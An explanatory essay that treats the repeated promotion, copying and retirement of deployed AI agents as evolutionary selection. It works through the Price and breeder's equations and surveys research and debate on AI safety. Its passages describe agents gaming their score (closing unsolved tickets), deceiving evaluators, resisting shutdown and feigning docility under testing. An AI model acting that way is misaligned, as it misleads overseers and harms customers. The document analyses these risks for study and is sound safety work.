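# Automated promotion and retirement of deployed AI agents as an unintended selection process

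## How keeping the best-scoring agents becomes selection

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks with some independence, working through a series of steps and using other software where needed. An organisation that runs many agents can score them, give the high scorers more work or run more copies of them, and withdraw the low scorers. If it also makes new agents by copying and editing the high scorers, it is doing roughly what an animal breeder does, whether or not it intends to. The biological theory of breeding and natural selection then applies to the agents as well.

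A company might run 20 customer-service agents that answer customers, look up orders, issue refunds and close tickets (the records of customers' requests). The agents differ only in their configuration: the language model, the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before every conversation), the tools, any memory kept from earlier conversations, and settings such as how random the model's word choice is. At the end of each month, a script counts the tickets each agent closed, retires the bottom four agents and promotes the top four by copying each one once. Someone edits the copies' prompts slightly, and the copies take over the retired agents' work.

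The score is the number of tickets closed. The company wants customers' problems solved at a reasonable cost, but nobody measures this intended quality directly.

A manager would probably describe the routine as dropping what doesn't work and doing more of what does. Its effects build up faster than "four out of twenty" suggests. A lineage is a configuration together with everything descended from it by copying and editing. Suppose a lineage starts with one agent and its members always outrank the rest. It grows to two agents after the first month, then four, then eight. Its members then hold all four of the promoted places and the lineage gains four agents a month, so after six months it includes all 20 agents in the department.

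### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether a population will evolve by selection comes from biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea and offers two new formulations.

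The company meets the first condition, variation, because its 20 prompts, toolsets and memories differ. It meets the second, differences in propagation, because the monthly script copies some configurations and removes others. It meets the third, heredity, because an edited copy shares most of its parent's prompt and all of its parent's tools, so it tends to close tickets at a similar rate.

Heredity is the condition most likely to fail in practice. An agent might score highest in March only because the queue sent it password resets while the others got billing disputes. In April, its copy gets the ordinary mix and scores in the middle. If all the differences in score came from such luck, the company would keep replacing four agents a month and the population would drift without adapting. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) makes a related point with reindeer.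 A wolverine that catches the slowest animals raises the average speed of the herd, whereas an avalanche may bury fast and slow alike. A small change in the set-up can restore heredity, though. If assignment to the password queue is one of the agent's settings, the copy gets the easy queue too.

Lewontin's 1985 restatement, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, describes heredity in terms of traits and holds that any trait that meets the three conditions may be expected to evolve. Besides speed, the company's agents differ in politeness, reply length and readiness to grant refunds, and these traits also pass to copies. If any of them affects the number of tickets closed, it will shift too.

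### Why nobody has to intend it

Lewontin pointed out that the three principles require little. They don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural. They also don't specify why some variants leave more descendants than others, and the variants need not compete for anything scarce. For example, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster.

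His review includes a case that involves no living things. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA in a solution with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Some copies contained errors, and some of those multiplied faster than the original. When the solution contained a substance that slows copying, one resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without that substance, both doubled every minute. The resistant variant took over in conditions that favored it, even though molecules have no aims.

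A process can still be selection when people make deliberate choices within it. Hodgson and Knudsen note that managers' deliberate decisions are part of the cause when firms go bankrupt, yet the resulting mix of firms may reflect no single person's decision. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for people keeping and breeding from their best animals with no plan to alter the breed. Two English farmers, Buckley and Burgess, kept flocks of Leicester sheep bred purely from the same original stock. After more than fifty years the flocks looked like different varieties, which neither man had expected or wanted. Similarly, the customer-service company sets the criterion and controls the copying, which is known as the breeder scenario (in the ecosystem scenario people control neither), but it doesn't choose everything that results from the criterion.

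Selection also doesn't require the agents to have any information about the contest they are in. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions and differed only in their system prompts. Agents that ran out of money were replaced by new ones, whose prompts were altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts. In one market, agents paid for each token (a fragment of a word) they produced. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the charge, give them feedback or let them keep any memory. The language model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payment rule either; it was instructed only to produce a variation.

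Over 25 rounds, the average agent's token use in that market fell from 309 to 160 per question. It did not fall in a comparison population where the researchers removed agents at random. The average fell because wordy agents went bankrupt and terse ones had descendants, not because any individual agent cut its token use.

### One-off choice, cumulative selection and training

People use the word "selection" for several processes that work quite differently, and only one of them is the subject here.

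A company that tries five vendors' agents and keeps the best has made a one-off choice. It can do no better than the best of the five. It may pick an agent that scores well for a bad reason, but the choice doesn't create new ways of doing so. Repeating the process without copying any agents doesn't change this. A firm that started with 20 agents, retired the bottom four each month and replaced none would have four left after four months and none after five. Hodgson and Knudsen call this subset selection, and point out that each round uses up variation until the process stops.

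Copying with modification removes that limit, because every imperfect copy gives the next round something new to select from. Hodgson and Knudsen call this generative selection and say it can in principle continue indefinitely. Richard Dawkins calls it cumulative selection, and in a passage quoted on the website Spiral Nature, its defining feature is that each generation's results are the starting point for the next. If each month's successful edit adds a compounding 2 per cent to the tickets an agent closes, then after two years the agents close about 60 per cent more than the originals did. Their prompts by then are ones that nobody would have written in one sitting and that were not among the first 20 candidates.

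Training, by contrast, changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output and that stay fixed during ordinary use. Training can accumulate a great deal of change, but within one model rather than across a succession of copies. In Hodgson and Knudsen's terms, learning changes an individual within the same population, whereas selection changes the make-up of the population without changing any individual. All of Pilgrim and colleagues' agents ran on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights never changed. A company that rents its model and has never trained one can therefore still be running cumulative selection, and may well not think of itself as developing AI.

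Real systems will often mix the two. If the company fine-tunes its copies (trains them a little further on its own data), training becomes another source of variation between them. If it copies an agent's memory along with the prompt, the agent's descendants inherit whatever it stored while deployed. Hodgson and Knudsen's definitions allow for this, although ordinary genetic inheritance does not work that way.

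### The gap between the score and what the company wants

The number of closed tickets was probably a sensible measure when the company chose it, because among the first 20 agents, those that understood customers' problems would have closed more.

Suppose that in March someone tidies a copied prompt and cuts a line telling the agent to check that the fix worked before closing the ticket. The new agent closes each ticket straight after its first reply. Some customers still have their problem and write in again, which opens a second ticket. The agent closes that one too, so one unsolved problem counts twice. In April the agent is among the top four and is copied, and its copies also lack the line. Later edits may further increase the number of tickets closed without solving the problem, and those edits will tend to survive.

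A loophole is a way to raise the score without raising the intended quality. With this one, worse answers produce a higher score, up to a point. Nobody was looking for it. The editor wanted a cleaner prompt, the agent followed its instructions, and the script counted correctly. Machine-learning researchers usually discuss such cases as reward hacking or specification gaming, where an agent obtains the specified reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. Pilgrim and colleagues distinguish such behavior from the effects of selection, since no individual agent in their experiment was exploiting anything.

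Goodhart's law is the general warning about measures. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it at a conference in Sydney in 1975, saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording is more familiar: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The law began as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, according to Goodhart's own account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018). Central banks had targeted the measures of the money supply that seemed to have the most stable relationship with national income, and by 1975 the relationships had broken down most severely for the measures they had picked. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) identify several distinct failures that share the name. In each, people optimise a metric so far that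 further optimisation does no good or does harm.

Steven Kerr described a version of this problem in management the same year, in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated 1995). In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), Brennan, Lo and Zhao apply Kerr's point to AI agents. They argue that even an agent that succeeds at its objective can behave in ways its designer did not intend.

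These older arguments differ from the case of the 20 agents, however, because they need somebody who responds to the incentive. Kerr starts from the observation that most organisms try to find out what earns a reward and then do it, or pretend to. Goodhart likewise explains the breakdown partly by people changing their behaviour because they now have an incentive to meet the target. Selection can produce the same result with nobody responding, because the agents at work in December are not the ones that were at work in January. Hiding the score from the agents, a natural precaution with human staff, therefore offers little protection here. Pilgrim and colleagues hid it completely, and the population adapted anyway.

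Goodhart also remarked that authorities that have set a target often want to show they have met it, and may go easy on manipulation that helps them do so. The same applies to deployed agents, where a manager who sees closed tickets rising every month has no pressing reason to ask why.

### How agents differ from employees

Companies have always promoted and dismissed people on imperfect measures, and most companies survive. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes several ways selection among AI agents inside a firm differs from selection among its staff. The list comes from a theoretical framework rather than measurements, but most of it is hard to dispute.

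The largest difference is copying. A firm cannot duplicate its best employee, but it can ask her to train a newcomer, who will pick up some of her habits over several months and bring others from elsewhere. A firm can copy an agent's entire configuration in moments, including its bad habits, and the copy differs only where somebody changes it. The copy's behaviour can still vary, since most models choose their words partly at random. Heredity is therefore close to perfect among agents, though weak among employees. Harré adds that agents do not compete for a limited number of senior posts. A good configuration can take over every conversation the company has, whereas a good employee gets one promotion.

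Agents are also measured differently from employees. A supervisor who reviews an employee once a year can usually consider more than a number, such as what colleagues say and how the employee handled a difficult customer. Agents produce a continuous record that software can score without anyone reading it, and Harré notes that their performance is often easier to quantify precisely than a person's. But an exact count of closed tickets measures the intended quality no better than a rough count does, and it lets the script separate agents by small differences that a human reviewer would have ignored.

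According to Harré, firms can modify AI systems orders of magnitude faster than human abilities develop. The customer-service company could run its monthly cycle every night instead and complete a year's worth of rounds in twelve days. A customer may take longer than that to notice that a promised refund never arrived.

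## What mathematical models predict when the score is imperfect

Animal breeders and evolutionary biologists use equations to predict how much one round of selection changes a population, and the same equations apply to agents that a company promotes and retires. They can be used to work out when a rise in the score comes with a rise in the quality it is meant to measure, and when that quality falls instead. Simulations and some recent theoretical papers cover many rounds of selection.

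### The Price equation

The most general result is the Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s. It splits the change in any trait's average into two parts. One part arises because some individuals leave more descendants than others, and the other because descendants differ from their parents. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the equation in a few lines.

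If the trait is reply length, z is the average number of words in an agent's replies, and w is the number of descendants the agent has after the monthly round, counting itself if it stays in service. In the customer-service company, w is 2 for the four promoted agents, 1 for the twelve in the middle and 0 for the four that the script retires. Δz is the average reply length of an agent's descendants minus its own.

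Next month's average is the average of w(z + Δz) over this month's 20 agents, because each agent counts once for every descendant. Subtracting this month's average leaves the average of wz minus the average of z, plus the average of wΔz. Since w averages 1, the first difference is the covariance of w and z, which gives

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. E is the average over all the agents. If the department grows or shrinks, both terms on the right must be divided by the average of w.

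Suppose the promoted agents' replies average 120 words, the middle agents' 150 and the retired agents' 180, for an overall average of 150. Selection alone lowers the average to 138, a covariance of −12, even though the script does not measure reply length. If the person editing the four new copies adds a 15-word apology to each one's replies, the overall average rises by 3 words, to 141 the next month.

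Frank stresses that the second term includes everything except selection. If the model's vendor released an update that made every agent wordier, that change would also appear in the second term.

### The breeder's equation and selection intensity

Predicting a response also requires knowing how much of a trait passes to copies. Frank follows the standard treatment and writes z = g + e, where g is the part that descendants inherit and e is the part that they don't, such as the effect of an easy queue in March. If copying brings no other change, a descendant's expected value is g, so Δz = −e and the second term of the Price equation is −Cov(w, e). The first term is Cov(w, g) + Cov(w, e), so the Cov(w, e) terms cancel and the sum is Cov(w, g).

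Breeders usually write this as

R = h²S

The selection differential S is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of all candidates. The heritability h² is the share of the trait's variance that comes from g, and the response R is the change that persists in the next generation. If the chosen agents closed 20 more tickets than average and half the variance is heritable, their copies should close about 10 more than average.

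Selection intensity, i, is S divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their spread). If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, i depends only on the proportion of candidates kept. To keep the top 20 per cent, the cutoff must be 0.84 standard deviations above the average. The height of the curve there is 0.280, and dividing this by 0.20 gives an intensity of 1.40. Keeping the top half gives 0.80 and keeping the top 1 per cent gives 2.67, so reducing the proportion kept from 20 per cent to 1 per cent slightly less than doubles the intensity.

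These figures are for large populations. In a group of 20 agents, the best four are about 1.33 standard deviations above the average. The company's routine has about two-fifths of the effect of refilling the whole department with copies of the top four, because the twelve agents in the middle stay in service.

### Effects on traits outside the score

The Price equation holds for any trait, including one that does not affect selection. Frank gives a version with two traits that both affect the number of descendants. Selection on one trait then contributes to the change in the other, in proportion to the covariance between them. Breeders call the change in an unselected trait a correlated response, and experimenters have measured it in laboratory organisms, farm animals and language-model agents.

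When copying depends only on the score, and the other trait passes fully to copies, the correlated response in a normally distributed population is

change in trait = i × Cov(trait, score) ÷ standard deviation of the score

The intended quality is itself such a trait, because the script has no access to it.

### A worked example with a loophole

Suppose an agent's score is V + L + noise. V comes from solving customers' problems. L comes from loopholes, such as closing a ticket before checking that the fix worked. The noise is luck that changes from month to month. All three are measured in tens of tickets. Copies inherit V and L in full, and copies of the top-scoring 20 per cent of agents replace the rest.

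In the first case, V, L and noise vary independently, with standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 1. Their variances add up to 2.25, so the standard deviation of the score is 1.5, and the chosen agents score 2.10 above average. Of that advantage, 0.93 is V, 0.23 is L, and the remaining 0.93 is noise, which disappears when the company measures the agents again. The copies use the loophole slightly more than their predecessors did, but about 80 per cent of the lasting gain comes from V.

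Now suppose that L has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with V. A negative correlation is plausible wherever a single habit affects both. For example, removing an agent's instruction to check its fix raises L and lowers V. The same selection now raises the lasting score by 1.92 but lowers V by 0.15.

| | Independent | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of V | 1 | 1 |
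| Standard deviation of L | 0.5 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of V and L | 0 | −0.6 |
| Score advantage of the chosen agents | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Part that was luck | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Lasting change in score | +1.17 | +1.92 |
| Change in L | +0.23 | +2.07 |
| Change in V | +0.93 | −0.15 |

V rises when its covariance with the score is positive and falls when that covariance is negative. The covariance equals the variance of V plus the covariance of V and L, which is 1 + 0 = 1 in the independent case and 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 in the trade-off case. It is negative when V and L are negatively correlated and the size of their correlation, multiplied by the standard deviation of L, exceeds the standard deviation of V. The highest scorers then rank high mainly because of the loophole, and agents that use it heavily tend to be worse at the job.

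Neither a larger standard deviation in L nor a negative correlation between L and V is enough alone to make V fall. If L has a standard deviation of 2 but no correlation with V, V still rises by 0.57. If the correlation is −0.6 but L keeps its original standard deviation of 0.5, V rises by 0.76. At that correlation, V falls once L's standard deviation exceeds 1.67.

Two common remedies, weaker selection and longer measurement, don't reverse the fall in V. Weaker selection makes the fall smaller. Longer measurement reduces the noise, which makes the fall slightly larger, and with no noise V drops by 0.17. Retesting the winners on the same score is misleading, because they keep 72 per cent of their advantage in the trade-off case and only 56 per cent in the independent case, so the trade-off population looks better run even though it is the harmful one.

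Selection also pushes V and L towards a negative correlation. In the independent case, a chosen agent with a modest V probably had a high L or good luck, so among the chosen agents their correlation is about −0.22. This is much too weak to reverse the sign by itself, but the relationship the company saw between V and L in its first 20 agents won't hold exactly among their descendants.

### Many rounds with a trade-off

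Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated what happens over many generations when quality and output conflict. Their model has 100 research labs, whose success depends mainly on publishing. One in ten of the new hypotheses they test is true. Labs can publish every positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative ones. Each lab's effort, meaning the care it takes over its methods, is rated from 1 to 100. More effort leads to fewer false positives but also fewer studies.

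At each time step, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, with occasional random changes that are as likely to raise effort as to lower it. No lab cheats or adjusts its methods in response to the incentives.

The labs began with an effort of 75 and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. When effort could evolve, it fell and false discoveries rose. The pressure towards low effort is strong. According to the model's formulas, a lab with an effort of 75 publishes about 8 papers in 100 time steps, and 36 per cent of them are wrong. A lab with an effort of 1 publishes 68, and 88 per cent are wrong. The low-effort lab also publishes more true findings, 8 against 5, along with 60 false ones.

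Smaldino and McElreath then let labs repeat one another's published studies. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained by publishing. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Some careless labs were never checked, and the top performers came from this group.

The main result has held up well. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a new version of the model, whose programmer worked from the published description without first seeing the original code. It reproduced four of the five target figures. The fifth was wrong in the original because a coding error had kept each lab's own replication rate from having any effect. With the error fixed, labs briefly carry out almost nothing but careless replications before they return to careless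 new research. *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2023) confirmed the error and found the original conclusions unaffected. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) also reproduced the decline before testing audits. A later version of the model, in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019), gave only marginally milder results when every lab could spawn new labs in proportion to its publications.

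It is harder to establish whether real science works this way. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24 and had not risen in about fifty years, despite published advice to raise it. This is consistent with selection, but also with scientists knowingly running small studies to publish more, and they say the evidence is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

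### Searching harder for the wrong thing

AI agents can also produce and test changes to themselves, which lab models based on random mutation don't include. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that generates several variants of itself in each generation. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to a target behaviour, and learning then moves the agent further towards that target.

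If the target is wrong, the agent approaches it at the same rate as it would approach the right one, so its measured performance improves just as quickly. Its true performance settles at a fixed distance from the best possible. Generating more variants per generation makes it settle sooner without reducing that distance.

Their model includes a second lineage that already behaves in the best way, and it eventually takes over because reproduction depends on real results. This correction can be very slow when the target is only slightly wrong. If the best behaviour is to choose some action 60 per cent of the time and the evaluator's target is 55 per cent, the population's shortfall shrinks by about 1 per cent per generation in the long run. The customer-service company has no such correction, because its script copies agents according to the score rather than their real results.

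### Agents that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) goes further and lets each AI design the next one. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI may design a successor very different from itself, and the population is unlikely to return to an earlier design. Harris therefore models evolution as movement along an endlessly branching tree of possible programs. Each program has fixed probabilities of proposing particular successors. People can't control these probabilities, but they do control fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing resources that a program's descendants receive.

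Fitness does not have to rise in such a model. If every program proposes a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, the whole population declines. Long-run success depends on the growth of a program's entire line of descendants, so a mediocre program that designs excellent successors can beat an excellent one that designs poor ones.

Harris proves that average fitness climbs to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some minimum probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can only produce more copies of itself. This η-locking condition means that some lineage preserves whatever fitness the population has reached. An organisation would come close to meeting it by always keeping some exact copies of each configuration and never letting anyone edit them.

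The most relevant result assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. It also assumes that the two parts evolve independently, so that a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. With locking and bounded fitness, the population then approaches the highest reachable level of both, because total fitness can reach its maximum only if each part does.

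This is the long-run version of the independent case in the worked example, where V and L both rose. The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If deception took resources away from capability, the highest total might come with a lot of deception, a little or none, depending on how much each added to the total.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators, but accepts that reward hacking could continue. The count of closed tickets, for example, is an objective test that had a loophole.

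The model leaves out communication between AIs, coalitions, and competition between lineages that respond to each other. Its programs cannot merge or borrow code, or change how they design successors in response to what people do. Harris calls the model extremely simplified and its conclusions provisional. The convergence theorem does not specify how many generations convergence would take.

### Rules of conduct and shared risk

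An organisation usually wants its agents to follow rules as well as finish tasks, and the two can conflict. Brennan and colleagues model a lineage whose copies each choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct, for example by sending a requested document or withholding it. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 per cent of generations and observing the rule in the other 20 per cent. The rewarded action is the same for every copy in a generation. Each copy that takes that action leaves the same number of new copies, and the rest leave none.

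A single copy does best by always choosing the task, since it then succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But a lineage in which every copy does this dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, which happens after five generations on average. Brennan and colleagues prove that the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 80 per cent of copies choose the task and 20 per cent choose the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time.

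Suppose each successful copy leaves two, and eight of ten generations reward the task while two reward the rule. The mixed lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 in each of the eight and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in each of the two, so it ends at nearly seven times its original size. The lineage that always does the task goes extinct. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole history, however, the task-only lineage would be larger. In about one repetition in ten, no generation rewards the rule and the task-only lineage grows by a factor of 1,024, which outweighs its extinction in the rest.

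The mixed lineage grows fastest because all the copies face the same risk at once, as when a regulator's ruling affects every copy in the same month. If each copy faced the risk separately, as when a customer objects to one agent's decision, a task-only lineage would lose about a fifth of its members each generation but would grow fastest. When the risk is shared in half of the generations, the best proportion of copies doing the task is 88 per cent.

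The mixed lineage follows the rule only as often as the environment rewards doing so, and Brennan and colleagues note that what the environment rewards may differ from what people ought to value. If people never reward the task in some situation, the fastest-growing lineage never does it there.

Many test environments check only whether the agent finished the task. In these environments, the lineage that always does the task grows fastest, whatever objectives its designers gave it, because selection acts only on what the agents do. To study agents that learned a rule elsewhere, Brennan and colleagues consider a learner that counts how often each action has been rewarded in a given situation and chooses actions in proportion to those counts. Each count starts at one.

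After people have rewarded this learner for following the rule on 100 occasions, it breaks the rule about 1 per cent of the time. It then takes 100 occasions in the sandbox before it breaks the rule half the time, but someone who checks one decision on each occasion will more likely than not have seen a violation by the twelfth. If the learner starts with 1,000 rewarded occasions instead, it takes 1,000 occasions in the sandbox to break the rule half the time, and the checker will more likely than not have seen a violation by the 37th. Ten times as much earlier experience therefore delays the first violation only about threefold. Running many copies at once makes the first violation come sooner.

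The protection also depends on memory. A learner that moves a tenth of the way towards each new observation reverses within seven sandbox occasions, however long its earlier training was. Brennan and colleagues found a similar contrast in small neural networks trained to predict which action people would reward. A network that kept retraining on its whole history broke the rule 12 per cent of the time after about 21 sandbox occasions per situation, while networks trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four. Brennan and colleagues don't claim that this carries over to deployed language models, but they propose an experiment to test whether it does.

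The erosion can happen even if no individual agent learns. Brennan and colleagues show that a population of lineages, each with a fixed habit, can follow the same path on average if the habits start out suitably varied. Selection shifts the mix towards the lineages that the sandbox rewards, just as counting shifts the learner.

Their conclusions depend on the all-or-nothing copying. If agents that choose the unrewarded action still leave some copies, the best mix changes and may disappear. The modeled agents can't ask for clarification or refer a decision to a person. They also can't manipulate whoever hands out the rewards, which rules out the deception that Harris considers.

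### What the models leave open

The Price equation is true by definition, and some critics therefore call it empty. Frank quotes Nowak and Highfield, who compare its answers to rabbits from a magician's hat. He agrees that the equation is an identity, but argues that identities are useful for separating selection from everything else, and that any method would need extra assumptions to forecast further ahead. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* explains that today's covariance gives only the immediate response, and that predicting tomorrow's covariance takes more information about how the traits are distributed. The fall of 0.15 in V therefore applies only to one round. Ten rounds would not simply lower V by 1.5, because selection uses up some of the variation and each month's edits add more.

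The worked example also assumes a normal curve, but loophole use may be distributed very differently. One agent may have found the loophole and earned the top score, while among the other 19 the score follows quality closely enough to make the overall correlation positive. A company that copied only the top scorer would then lower the intended quality, even though the score was a good guide to it on average.

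The lab simulation assumes that care and output conflict, so it shows what follows from such a conflict but is no evidence that one exists in any particular company. Harris likewise assumes that deception is advantageous. The size of these effects among deployed agents depends on how much loophole use varies and how it correlates with quality, and none of these papers measures either. To find out, a company would have to assess the intended quality directly, and even then a small department might not learn much. In the trade-off case, the correlation between V and the score is only −0.11, which a company could not reliably distinguish from zero even by auditing all 20 of its agents.

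## Arguments over whether human-run selection produces safe agents

Several biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued by analogy with wild animals, farm animals and competitive markets, because equations alone can't show how often selection on a score lowers the quality people intended to select for. They disagree mainly about how much it matters that people do the selecting.

### Competition and selfish traits

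On the pessimistic view, human involvement matters little. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that the most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise using Lewontin's three conditions. Companies and users adapt agents to their own needs, which creates variation. Successive agents resemble each other because developers build new agents from old ones, and even a model trained from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before. Agents that are cheaper or more accurate spread further. The customer-service company does all this within one department, whereas Hendrycks describes whole industries, where firms also copy their rivals' best agents.

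In the technical sense used here, an agent is selfish if its behaviour helps its own information to spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends this. Male lions that kill other males' cubs are selfish in this sense because they leave more offspring. The definition is so broad that it includes an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless, even if the AI has no concept of a human. This makes it easier to conclude that selection produces selfish agents, but also makes that conclusion less alarming than the word "selfish" suggests.

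Hendrycks argues mainly that rules reduce performance. Suppose one firm tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The second firm's agents have all the first firm's options and more, so they will sometimes earn more and never need to earn less. An agent that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off, and an agent that only seems useful can spread as well as one that is useful. Firms that copy the best-performing agents copy these traits too, as long as nobody detects the bad behaviour.

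Hendrycks doubts that people can simply select against such traits. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because people with those tendencies restrain themselves when they might be caught. Tests can be fooled in the same way. Volkswagen installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests, so the rules rewarded its cars for passing the test rather than for being clean. In an appendix, Hendrycks also says the distinction between natural and artificial selection is unhelpful here. A firm under competitive pressure picks the agents that keep it competitive, which may not be the ones its managers would ideally want.

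### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think much less follows from this than Hendrycks concludes. They say he starts from a minimal definition of natural selection that includes dog breeding, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result.

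Biologists usually judge whether an animal is domesticated by whether humans control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. An AI system would "go feral" if it copied itself without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems over many generations could gravely endanger human societies.

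They also think foresight makes AI development less Darwinian than evolution in the wild. Engineers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from unrelated systems, while natural selection mostly works through small changes within a line of descent. This is less true of the customer-service company, where the edits are small and selection involves no foresight beyond what went into choosing the score.

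Boudry and Friederich point out that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could breed highly lethal AI systems and keep full control of their reproduction, and some people have bred dogs to be vicious. They claim that the results depend on what the breeders want, and that most buyers of AI don't want selfishness.

They argue that competition need not change this, and their best example is commercial aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about crashes, regulators set standards and an airline with a bad record loses business. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

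Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an intelligent agent might work out what people are selecting for and pretend to be docile. They reply that this objection presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For selection to produce selfishness, each generation of agents would have to become slightly more selfish without its designers ever responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. Harris has since modelled one way it could happen, although the model assumes that deceiving evaluators is advantageous.

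### How breeding might fail

In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a warning from the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels. They make much the same division as Boudry and Friederich, but call the two cases the breeder scenario and the ecosystem scenario. They consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. But they think it can still go wrong, for a reason that the comparison with dogs and cattle obscures.

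Farmers selected for traits such as milk yield, which did not affect farmers' ability to control the animals' reproduction. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive capacity, and people control animals largely because people have more of it. A figure caption in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says only that selecting for this trait "may erode control".

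In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay the best grandmasters but are no harder to control than before. Boudry thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that skill can exist without a desire for control, but it is less reassuring about agents with wider powers. A chess program can only make moves, and the rules determine whether it has won. A customer-service agent writes to the customers it is meant to satisfy and closes the tickets that determine its score. A more capable agent has more ways to affect the evidence about its own work, even if it has no desire to escape anyone's control.

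### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's argument as a commentary, with a short reply dated 2 July 2026. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how much protection human control provides in the meantime.

Müller and colleagues objected that the domestication argument presumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so hobbyists, competitors and criminals all affect which versions spread. Even if a developer selects for docility, a platform that uses the model may later select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding, as when thousands of medieval farmers with different tastes produced crop varieties and dog breeds without a central programme. Such a mixture of aims also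 makes it less likely that every lineage will converge on one type. If a platform breeds addictive agents, the harm comes from the platform's pursuit of profit, as it did when tobacco companies designed addictive cigarettes.

The point about mixed aims is a good one, but it holds only if companies' aims differ. If a thousand companies all judge agents by the number of tickets they close, they are all selecting for the same thing. It also makes little difference to the agents' behavior whether people or evolution are to blame.

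*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its "phenotype", meaning its observable behaviour, because nobody will understand its inner workings well enough. Testing behaviour is a poor way to find rare but catastrophic failures. An agent that makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a test of 1,000 conversations without making it.

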